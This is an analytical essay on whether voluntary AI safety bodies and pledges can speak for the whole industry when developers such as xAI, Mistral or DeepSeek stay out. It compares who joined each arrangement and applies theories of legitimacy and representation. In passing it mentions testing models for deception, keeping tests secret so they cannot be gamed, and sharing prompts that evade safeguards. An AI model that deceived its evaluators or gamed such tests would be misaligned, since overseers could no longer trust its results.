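# Voluntary AI safety bodies when some developers stay out: legitimacy and representativeness

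## What voluntary safety bodies are and what it means to speak for a field

A voluntary safety body is a standing organisation that companies choose to join in order to agree on safety practice or promote it. Firms in chemicals, nuclear power and finance had such bodies decades before artificial intelligence companies did. The founders of AI bodies have mostly been frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. No AI body has yet included every important developer. Some firms decline, some leave, some accept only part of the terms, and some are never invited. The bodies still publish guidance, meet ministers and talk about "the industry". Whether they can do so legitimately depends on what they claim and on whose behalf.

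### Bodies, pledges and statutory self-regulators

A pledge is a text that companies sign once. One example is the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment on frontier AI that six companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. A pledge has signatories but no members, and it has no staff to revise the text or check who kept to it unless someone arranges for that later.

A standing body continues to operate after the signing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, in July 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised a charter, an executive board, funding and an advisory board. Almost three years later, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, three of the founders were using the FMF to share information about a problem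 the announcement does not mention, rivals who train cheap imitations on the outputs of the founders' models.

A self-regulator backed by statute also has members, but its rules have legal force. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, for example, oversees brokerage firms in the United States, and a broker who dislikes its rules generally cannot stay out. FINRA is reportedly the model for a new AI body, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, September 2026). But *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, in The Information, reports that the three companies are going ahead "on their own, without government oversight". If both reports are right, the companies can copy FINRA's form but not the legal duty to belong, which only a legislature can impose.

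### Three claims a body can make

Suppose that ten companies develop advanced AI models and four of them set up a body, the Council. Its rules require members to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release and to tell one another about any serious incident within 72 hours. The four serve 80% of all users and trained three of the five strongest models. The Council's coverage, the share of the field inside it, is 40% if one counts developers, 60% if one counts leading models and 80% if one counts users. All three figures are correct, but the Council will probably prefer to publicize the highest.

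The Council can now present its testing rule in three ways:

- "This is what our members do." Call this the membership claim. It is a report about four firms, and it needs only to be accurate and to have the four firms' permission.
- "This is what the field considers good practice." This is the field claim, a report about ten firms. Agreement among four of them is some evidence for it but not much. The Council would have to ask the other six, or show that they already test their models in the same way.
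- "This is what every developer should be held to." The universal claim is no longer a report at all. It is a demand on six firms that agreed to nothing, and it usually looks towards somebody else (a government, an insurer, a large customer) to do the holding.

The claim to speak for the field is easy to confuse with the claim that a testing practice is good. Whether the practice is good depends on whether the tests catch dangerous models, and four firms could be right about that while the other six are wrong. The Council may well have this expertise, but being right about safety does not show what the other six firms think, and does not by itself entitle anyone to give them orders.

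In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf gives a reason why each claim should need more authority than the one before. He argues that legitimacy is needed to explain why people should comply with a policy that goes against their own interests or convictions. The need therefore grows with the importance of the interests the policy may violate. Scharpf is writing about governments, but the reasoning seems to carry over to voluntary bodies. The membership claim barely affects the six outsiders. The field claim can damage their reputation, since a firm that does not run the tests now appears to fall below the standard of its own profession. The universal claim can lose them money, delay them by months or take away their right to sell.

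In practice, the wording shifts from speaking for members to speaking for the whole field. The FMF's founders, then four companies, wrote of a library of solutions "to support industry best practices and standards", which is how a body speaking for the field would put it. But they described identifying best practices as an aim rather than something already done, and said they would work on it with governments, academics and civil society.

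### Legitimacy as belief and as right

"Legitimate" has two senses, and a body can be legitimate in one of them and not in the other.

Legitimacy, in the sociological sense, depends on what other people think. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. Most research on organisations has followed this definition since. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later handbook chapter that Suchman co-wrote, shortens it to "perceived appropriateness", dropping "desirable" because the word invites confusion with status and reputation. The change is useful here because the Council gets plenty of prestige from its four famous companies, but people can admire all four without thinking they are the right ones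 to write the rules.

Suchman distinguished three grounds for the belief. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on people finding the organisation comprehensible or taking it for granted. A corporate customer may accept the Council's testing rule because it saves the trouble of writing one. A safety researcher may approve of rivals warning one another about accidents. A civil servant may never think to question the Council because industries commonly have associations.

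Audiences can disagree about an organisation's legitimacy, and they can change their verdicts. Deephouse and colleagues sort the outcomes into four categories: accepted (nobody has examined the organisation lately), proper (somebody has, and it passed), debated, and illegitimate. A loud refusal from one of the six outsiders could move the Council from accepted to debated overnight, even if the Council's own conduct hasn't changed. The chapter also quotes David Knoke's older definition of legitimacy for associations, which is acceptance of an association's right to exist and to pursue its affairs in its own manner. The six outsiders can accept that right and still deny that the Council may make rules for them.

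*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) is about bodies that make rules for others, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). It defines legitimacy in the normative sense as "the right to rule", where ruling means issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing breaches or rewarding obedience. If an institution has this right, the people it addresses have what the paper calls content-independent reasons to comply, which hold whether or not they think a particular rule is good. In the paper's example, someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule he finds useless.

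So a Council member that considers 72 hours too short still has a reason to report within 72 hours, because the Council set that deadline. The six outsiders may have excellent reasons to report incidents quickly, but those reasons come from the merits of the rule or from the law, not from the Council's decision.

A body can have some authority over a field without everyone's consent. Buchanan and Keohane reject the parallel view that a global institution needs the consent of every state. Consent is sometimes not enough, because a weak state with no practical alternative to joining the WTO has hardly joined freely. (The same would be true of a small developer whose customers buy only from Council members.) Requiring unanimous consent is also too demanding, because it gives every holdout a veto, including tyrannies. Buchanan and Keohane still hold a strong presumption that a global institution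 is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it, but they allow exceptions. For example, they point out that if an institution exists to restrain unjust wars, opposition from a democracy waging one hardly discredits it.

This may not transfer well to companies, since nobody elects them and their consent does not carry the consent of a people. But the point about exceptions does seem to transfer. If a developer stays out because it wants to skip the tests, its refusal to join is weak evidence against the testing rule.

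### Input and output

Scharpf names two sources of legitimacy, in either sense, for modern democracies. Input legitimacy, or "government by the people", rests on trust that institutions respond to the preferences of the governed. Output legitimacy, or "government for the people", rests on trust that policies will solve the common problems of the governed. The Council's input legitimacy depends on who has a say when it drafts a rule, and its output legitimacy depends on whether the rule prevents harm.

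Suppose that testing works and the four members catch two dangerous models before release. The output argument for the Council is now strong, but the input argument for applying its rules to the other six firms is as weak as before. Scharpf denies, at least for national democracies, that success on one side can fully make up for a deficit on the other. He also finds a tension within the output side, because safeguards against the abuse of power usually give more players a veto, which reduces the capacity to solve problems. A Council that admitted all ten firms and required unanimity would be well guarded against abuse by its four founders, but it might never agree on any rules.

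Majority voting is a solution only within a demos, a political community whose majority may bind its minority, and Scharpf observes that not every collection of people is one. Ten competing companies are probably not a demos. If the Council grew from four members to six, it would include a majority of the field but still have no evident right to bind the other four. For the European Union, Scharpf suggests a less ambitious approach in which groups of states can adopt solutions by consensus that apply only to the group when general agreement is out of reach. For the Council, that means keeping to the membership claim.

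*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Vivien Schmidt, 2010) later added a category between the two, "throughput", which covers the efficiency, accountability and transparency of the process and its openness to consultation. The Council could improve on this measure without gaining members by publishing its drafts and answering comments on them.

These ideas were developed for states, and Scharpf's "people" are citizens. The Council's voters are firms, so everyone else would lack a vote even if all ten developers took part.

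### Resembling a group and having its authority

To speak for a field is also to represent it, and representation too can mean several things. The standard account is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises it as four views. Formalistic representation concerns how representatives get their position and whether the people they represent can penalise them. Descriptive representation concerns how much representatives resemble those people. Symbolic representation depends on whether the represented accept someone as standing for them, and substantive representation depends on whether the representative serves their interests.

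Whether a safety body resembles its field is a separate question from whether the field has authorised it. Suppose the Council's four members are a very large company, a start-up, a firm from outside the United States, and an open-weight developer (a company that publishes a model's trained parameters so that others can run and change it). They resemble the field fairly well, but the other six firms did not choose them and cannot instruct or remove them. Now suppose all ten firms vote to send the four largest American companies, all with closed models, to negotiate with a government. This delegation has the field's full authority even though it looks nothing like the field.

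A more recent paper, *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, makes a related distinction between acting for someone, as elected politicians act for voters, and portraying something, as a picture does. The field claim is a portrayal, so it should be judged by its accuracy, and the Council could accurately describe the practices of firms that never authorised it to speak. The universal claim needs more than accuracy, because even a perfect description of a firm does not commit that firm to anything.

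An organisation can represent people without being elected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that multinational corporations and non-governmental organisations increasingly speak for people who never voted for them. It cites Andrew Rehfeld's theory that someone represents a group when the relevant audience accepts them as the group's representative. By that test, the Council would represent the field as soon as ministers treated it as the field's voice. This may well describe how such bodies gain influence, but it offers little to the six firms that the ministers did not call.

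### Five ways of being absent

The six outsiders are not all outside for the same reason, and the reason affects what the Council can claim.

Firm E was invited to join the Council and declined. This is abstention in the ordinary sense, and the Council cannot claim E's agreement to anything. Whether the Council can still claim to speak for the field depends on why E declined. If E believes that the tests fail to measure danger, then the field disagrees about good practice and the Council should not say otherwise. If E runs the same tests and objects only to the membership fee, the Council can still claim to speak for the field.

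Firm F joined and left after a year. It consented when it joined, but Buchanan and Keohane ask for continuing consent, and F's ended when it left. F has also seen how the Council works from the inside, so its complaints deserve more attention than E's, unless it left because the other members had caught it breaking a rule.

Firm G signed in part, accepting the 72-hour rule but rejecting the testing rule, so the Council can speak for five firms on incidents and four on testing. A single coverage figure would either overstate its coverage on testing or understate it on incidents.

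Firm H is ineligible because its models are less capable than the Council requires, so its absence is not evidence of its opinions. Its absence may not weaken the Council much either, provided the requirement fits the Council's purpose, since a body concerned with the most capable models can reasonably leave out firms that do not build them. Other criteria leave more room for choice. The FMF's announcement opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, as the FMF defines them, show "strong commitment to frontier model safety", and are willing to contribute to joint work. An outsider can more or less check whether a company has a frontier model, but strong commitment is a matter of judgement, and the announcement does not specify who decides. If existing members decide, they also choose which firms count as the responsible part of the field.

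Firms I and J met every requirement, but the Council never invited them. Their absence is therefore the Council's doing and is not evidence of what they think. It badly damages the input side, because the Council could have heard from both firms by sending a letter, and it is also the easiest absence to fix.

Real cases will not always fit one heading. Suppose the Council required every member to be able to withdraw a model after release. An open-weight developer cannot do that, because other people have copies of its model on their own machines. Even if the Council sincerely invited it to join, the developer might have no way to accept without giving up its business. It would have formally declined even though the rule effectively excluded it, and a reporter who counts the names on the membership list would record it as a refuser.

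## Who joined and who stayed out of the AI industry's voluntary arrangements

Between July 2023 and November 2026, AI developers entered five well-known voluntary arrangements on the safety of advanced models. Companies set up one of them, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), and governments convened the other four. Only Anthropic and OpenAI joined all five. Google and Meta did not join one of the arrangements, and Microsoft did not join another. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, three Chinese developers with leading models in 2026, joined none.

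| Arrangement | Date | Convener | Who joined | Notable absences | Kind of absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July and September 2023 | US government | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; then Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Probably not approached; several were only months old |
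| FMF | July 2023 | Firms | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from May 2024 | xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Unknown; a firm has to meet admission criteria |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | Sixteen firms at first, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi | Unknown; probably not approached |
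| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | President Trump | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, all non-US developers | Abstention by Microsoft and Amazon, if they had the chance to sign; the others probably not invited |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | French government | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Nvidia, all Chinese developers | Abstention for as long as the text stays open; first invitations unclear |

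(xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which some sources from 2026 call SpaceXAI or SpaceX.)

The least certain part of this record is whether an absent developer declined to join or was never invited. Conveners publish the names of signatories but rarely say whom they invited, and companies that stay out don't have to explain why. No developer is known to have signed only part of any of the five arrangements, whereas xAI signed part of the European Union's Code of Practice and Meta refused to sign any of it.

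### Two beginnings in July 2023

The Biden administration obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies in July 2023 and the same promises from eight more in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the fifteen companies agreed to test products internally and externally before release, guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) described these as steps companies could take immediately while the administration worked on regulation.

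The fifteen signatories included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which are known for design and business software rather than frontier models, and Scale AI, which made its name by preparing data for other firms' models. The total therefore does not show how many of the firms that could build a dangerous model had signed.

The FMF began in the same month with a much shorter list of members. Its four founders had all just made the White House commitments, as had Amazon and Meta, which joined on 20 May 2024, according to the FMF. No company had left by December 2025, when the board listed in the FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) consisted of one employee from each of the six companies. The advisory board that the founders promised in 2023, with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", does not appear in the report.

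The organisation is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. It publishes guidance on testing, security and risk thresholds, and since mid-2025 it has directly managed the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its founders and several philanthropists paid for. The fund's second round of grants, in November 2025, gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients.

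Members have also had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models (for example, prompts that get around safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Only member firms signed it. If Google finds a way around the safeguards on most chatbots, it can use the agreement to tell Anthropic, but not xAI or Mistral. The FMF hopes to extend the arrangement to "the broader frontier AI ecosystem" over time.

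### What a firm must show to join the FMF

In the 2023 announcement, Google and the other founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excludes every model already on the market. The founders presumably did not intend that, but their wording gave outsiders little idea of which models qualified.

By June 2025 the criteria were more concrete. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed three:

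- **Capability.** The firm must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **A track record of safety.** The firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life and that a review may delay or suspend a release. It must also show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
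- **Intention to contribute.** The firm must take part in the FMF's workshops and activities, and support its safety work financially for at least three years.

Outsiders can check more under these criteria than under the 2023 ones, such as whether xAI has published guidelines for evaluating risk. But someone must still judge whether a review process could stop a profitable release, and neither the membership page nor the annual report explains who makes that judgment or whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

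The financial commitment probably doesn't keep large developers out. If the six members supplied all the 2025 revenue in equal shares, each paid $500,000, or $1.5 million over three years at that rate. The actual split isn't public, but sums of this size are minor for a company that trains frontier models.

The duty to acknowledge risk matters more for what the FMF can claim. A developer that considers talk of catastrophe overblown cannot join without publicly saying nearly the opposite. The requirement seems reasonable for a safety body, since members who deny the danger would have little reason to work on it. But it also means that members agree the danger exists partly because they had to acknowledge it to join. The FMF therefore could not report a poll of its members on whether frontier models are risky as the opinion of the field.

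The annual report makes one claim about FMF's members and another about the whole industry. It describes a March 2025 brief on how much to disclose about biological safety tests as reflecting "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms", which the six members are well placed to report. It describes a May 2025 brief as highlighting "emerging industry consensus" on the level of biological capability at which a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. Outside biosafety experts took part in the working group behind these briefs, which is some reason to trust the content. But their involvement doesn't show that developers outside FMF agree, and the annual report offers no evidence of what xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek think of the threshold.

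When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum called itself "the only industry-supported body dedicated to advancing the safety of frontier AI models". This description is narrow enough to exclude the Partnership on AI, an older body that includes both companies and non-profits. The Forum could also be the only body of its kind and still represent very little of the field.

It is not clear why xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members. The membership page gives an address for enquiries, so firms need not wait for an invitation, but neither that page nor the annual report shows whether any of these developers applied. They may have chosen to stay out or failed the safety criteria, or neither side may have raised the matter.

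### Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day after Amazon and Meta joined the FMF, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.

The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during deployment, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If they could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. Each company chose its own thresholds, so two signatories could keep this promise and still accept quite different levels of risk. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February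 2025, to assign responsibility for the work internally, and to be open with outsiders, including governments, about how they carried it out.

The Seoul commitments have the widest geographical spread of the five arrangements. Their first signatories came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The signatories include xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, which are not members of the FMF. Signing a text at a summit is easier than joining an organisation, because it involves no subscription and no workshops with competitors. An invitation from two governments may also be harder to refuse than one from four rivals. Either difference could explain why xAI signed at Seoul but is not in the FMF, so its absence from the FMF does not mean that it rejects safety commitments in general.

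DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul, and few people outside China would have noticed at the time. Eight months later it was at the top of the app charts. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson described its model as equal to the latest version of ChatGPT's, cheaper to build and free for anyone to copy. The Seoul list now had a large gap, without any company refusing or leaving. In this industry, a figure for how many of the major developers have signed can go out of date within a year.

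The Paris summit did not close the gap. Olson credits the earlier summits with specific commitments from large AI firms on testing, but found the Paris statement vague and mostly about economic opportunity. Sixty countries signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. A count of missing signatures would group the two governments together, although their complaints differed. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", while a British spokesperson wanted more practical clarity on global governance.

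### The White House Accord

The Accord of September 2026 is one page long. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". A legal commentary on Mondaq breaks it down into four layers of control inside and around each company:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that get into technical systems in unintended ways.
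- An internal team checks whether this monitoring works and whether somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. No agency supervises it, and it carries no penalties. Mondaq also notes that it does not set qualifications for auditors or require anyone to publish their findings. The Accord's text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

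The Accord began as a pledge but has since acquired some features of a standing body. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which the FMF also does, and four of the six signatories are FMF members. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met all six companies to discuss carrying out the Accord. CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

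These dates make the Accord easier to check than most pledges, because a company either has or has not hired an auditor by December 31. But they do not broaden its membership, and the companies at the December meeting were the same six that had signed in September.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the September event but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. If that account is right and the organisers offered them the text, they abstained. If they were not at the event, or attended only as guests, this may be closer to exclusion.

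General opposition to safety commitments probably does not explain why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the Accord. Both made the 2023 White House commitments, signed in Seoul and belong to the FMF. Six weeks after the Accord, Microsoft signed the Paris Call, which also asks developers to accept independent evaluation. Amazon signed neither 2026 text, so there is less evidence about its reasons.

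Who drafted the terms may have affected who joined. Stan cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then wrote the draft. A rival could have good reason not to sign terms that Meta had written, even if it liked the idea of auditors. The reports also make it less clear whether government or industry was the convener, because the President hosted the ceremony but a company that would have to follow the rules seems to have drafted them.

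All six signatories are American. The White House probably did not ask any Chinese developer to sign, so the absence of DeepSeek and Moonshot is not evidence of what they think about external audits.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, many of them by video. They included heads of state and government, researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, and executives from seven AI companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call.

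The signatories begin, in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), by reaffirming "our shared interest and common responsibility" in building advanced AI that is safe and widely available. They then divide the work. As ABC Color sets it out, the developers of advanced models undertake to:

- inform the public about the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their systems
- make it possible for qualified independent experts to evaluate them
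- establish mechanisms for interrupting their operation
- strengthen internal oversight

Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Governments, developers and researchers are to jointly create a common framework for evaluating models, especially for malicious use and loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promise to improve early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and to consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

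Critics focused on the fact that the Call is non-binding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought it lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had no objection to the statement's contents, only to the lack of regulators to follow it up.

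The Paris Call's signatories are six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society organisations (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri), according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office. It is the only one of the five arrangements that governments, companies and civil society groups have all signed.

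The list of participants again differed from the list of signatories. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, by the German news agency dpa-AFX, lists none of their countries as signatories. Global News counts Japan as an early endorser, perhaps because Japan took part in the meeting. According to dpa-AFX, no official representative of the European Union was on the list of participants, although the EU makes common rules in many areas of regulation. Seven companies sent executives and ten signed, so at least three signed without sending an executive.

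BetaKit reported that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. xAI, Nvidia and Amazon are not among the ten companies either. So of the six companies that had signed the Accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Google and Meta had just promised Trump that they would hire external auditors, so their absence is probably not a refusal of outside scrutiny. The membership lists don't show their reasons, but they may object to the public repository or to clearer liability, or they may prefer to deal with Washington.

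The Paris Call remains open to new signatories, so a company's absence can become a choice over time. A company that nobody contacted before 9 November had not chosen to stay out by that date, but if it knows about the Call a year later, is free to sign and still has not, it is in effect abstaining. Chinese developers may be a partial exception, since they might not feel free to sign an international declaration that their own government has not signed.

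The makeup of each list also tends to reflect who drew it up. American companies founded the FMF, which has only American members, and an American president assembled a group of six American companies. A French president obtained a list on which six of the ten companies are based outside the United States, including Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada. The Canadian government, which had recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, also signed. The most varied list came from Seoul, where two governments on different continents produced it jointly. Five cases are a small sample, but they suggest that what looks like a developer's choice to join or stay out partly reflects whom the convener invited.

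### How much of the field is inside?

The share of the field that each arrangement covers depends on which developers are counted. One possible list is ten developers with leading models in 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and Zhipu. The FMF covers the first four, or 40%. The Accord covers those four and xAI, or 50%. Ten companies signed the Paris Call, but only three of them (OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral) are on this list, so it covers 30%. Several of the other seven company signatories do quite different work. For instance, Synthesia makes video avatars, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting other people's models.

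Counting developers gives Xiaomi the same weight as OpenAI, which will seem wrong to anyone who worries mainly about the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google set every record on that index from March 2023 to September 2026. All three belong to the FMF and signed the Accord, so both arrangements cover 100% of the developers that set records. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) that the same three companies are reportedly planning would also cover 100%, even if they were its only members.

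Five of the ten developers are based outside the United States: Mistral, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and Zhipu. None of them is in the FMF or the Accord.

The same five are also the developers on the list best known for open-weight models, so the FMF and the Accord cover none of that group either. This result depends heavily on the definition of an open-weight developer. Meta has released both open and closed models, and including it means each arrangement covers one of six. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also each published the weights of some models. If one such release is enough, nine of the ten developers qualify, and the FMF covers three of the nine.

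| Measure | FMF | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten developers | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Developers that set a capability record | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Developers based outside the US | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Developers best known for open weights | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Developers that have published any model's weights | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

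The comparison also depends on which developers are counted, even when membership stays the same. Amazon and Microsoft both build their own models and belong to the FMF but not the Accord. Adding them to the original ten puts the FMF ahead, with six of twelve developers to the Accord's five. If Nvidia, which signed the Accord but is not in the FMF, is also added, the two tie at six of thirteen.

### Matching the measure to the claim

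Each of these figures suits a particular kind of statement, and a body can mislead people by using an accurate figure to support the wrong kind.

If the FMF claimed that the companies most likely to meet a new danger first have agreed to warn one another about it, capability records would be a sensible way to check. The three record-setters have been first to each new level for more than three years, and all of them are party to the information-sharing agreement, so Xiaomi's absence hardly affects the claim.

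Now suppose it wants to claim that dangerous biological capabilities will reach the public only behind safeguards. Capability records are a poor measure for this because they show who reached a level first, not who reached it later. A dangerous level of skill in virology is still dangerous when the fifth or eighth developer reaches it, so the relevant group is every developer that can reach that level. Open-weight developers need particular attention because they cannot recall a released model. On this subject, the FMF's zero out of five is more informative than its three out of three.

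The Paris Call's signatories promise mechanisms to interrupt a system's operation, which raises a related difficulty. Mistral can switch off a service it runs, but not a copy of its model on somebody else's computer. If the promise covers only the services that developers run, it covers open-weight models less fully than the list of signatories suggests. If it covers every copy, Mistral has promised something it cannot do.

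A claim of international agreement needs a count of participants by country. Agreement among six American companies is evidence of what American companies accept, but it doesn't establish that "developers worldwide" agree, even if those six build the best models in the world. The Seoul commitments support such a claim better than the FMF or the Accord does, but only weakly, because only one of their first sixteen signatories was Chinese. For a rule about labelling AI-generated images, the share of users or images covered would be more useful than any count of developers, since one popular service can produce more images than a dozen obscure ones.

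A more modest claim about membership, such as "Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors," needs no coverage figure because it would be true however many other companies there were.

Both 2026 texts include language addressed to everyone. According to Mondaq, the Accord states that every company developing and deploying frontier models should have robust internal controls, but it presents the specific measures as commitments of the participating companies. The Paris Call, according to ABC Color, requires every actor in the AI ecosystem to take on responsibilities suited to its role. Even signatures from nine of the ten developers, however, would not bind the tenth.

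## The case for going ahead without every developer

A partial body cannot bind the developers outside it, and its supporters do not claim otherwise. They argue that the most important developers could begin work now, and that waiting for every developer to join might mean never starting. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made the most detailed such proposal. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body based on it, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

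### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis argues that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that a commercial and geopolitical race leaves developers without the time to make it safe. He wants the United States to take the first step by setting up a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. Kellerman, in *AI*, took his reasoning to be that starting in one country is better than not starting at all.

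The body would work in stages:

1. It chooses benchmarks and sets thresholds on them. A model that passes the thresholds is "frontier-class" and its developer is a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether its models are open or closed. All other models are exempt.
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception, with help from federal agencies and the US National Labs.
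3. The body revises the tests, perhaps every quarter. At first it consults the labs about them, but later it writes its own and keeps them secret, so that developers cannot tune their models to pass.
4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

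A developer would qualify by building a capable enough model, which leaves less to the founders' discretion than the FMF's membership criteria do. But during the voluntary stage, a qualifying lab could still refuse to share anything.

Hassabis wanted the body to operate within months, ideally "before year-end", partly because the government had begun to intervene without a settled procedure. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. The leading developers' likely alternative to a standards body was therefore improvised control by Washington, which may have made a body look more attractive than it had a year earlier.

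### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft wanted

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella were among those who praised the proposal, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. A week after the essay appeared, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was building.

OpenAI had been asking for something similar, with a larger role for government. In June it published a blueprint that would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Later that month, after AI executives had lunch with President Trump and other world leaders, OpenAI's Chris Lehane described "a coalescing" of countries and laboratories in favour of common standards (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). In September the company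 called for common measurements and incident reporting under American leadership in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

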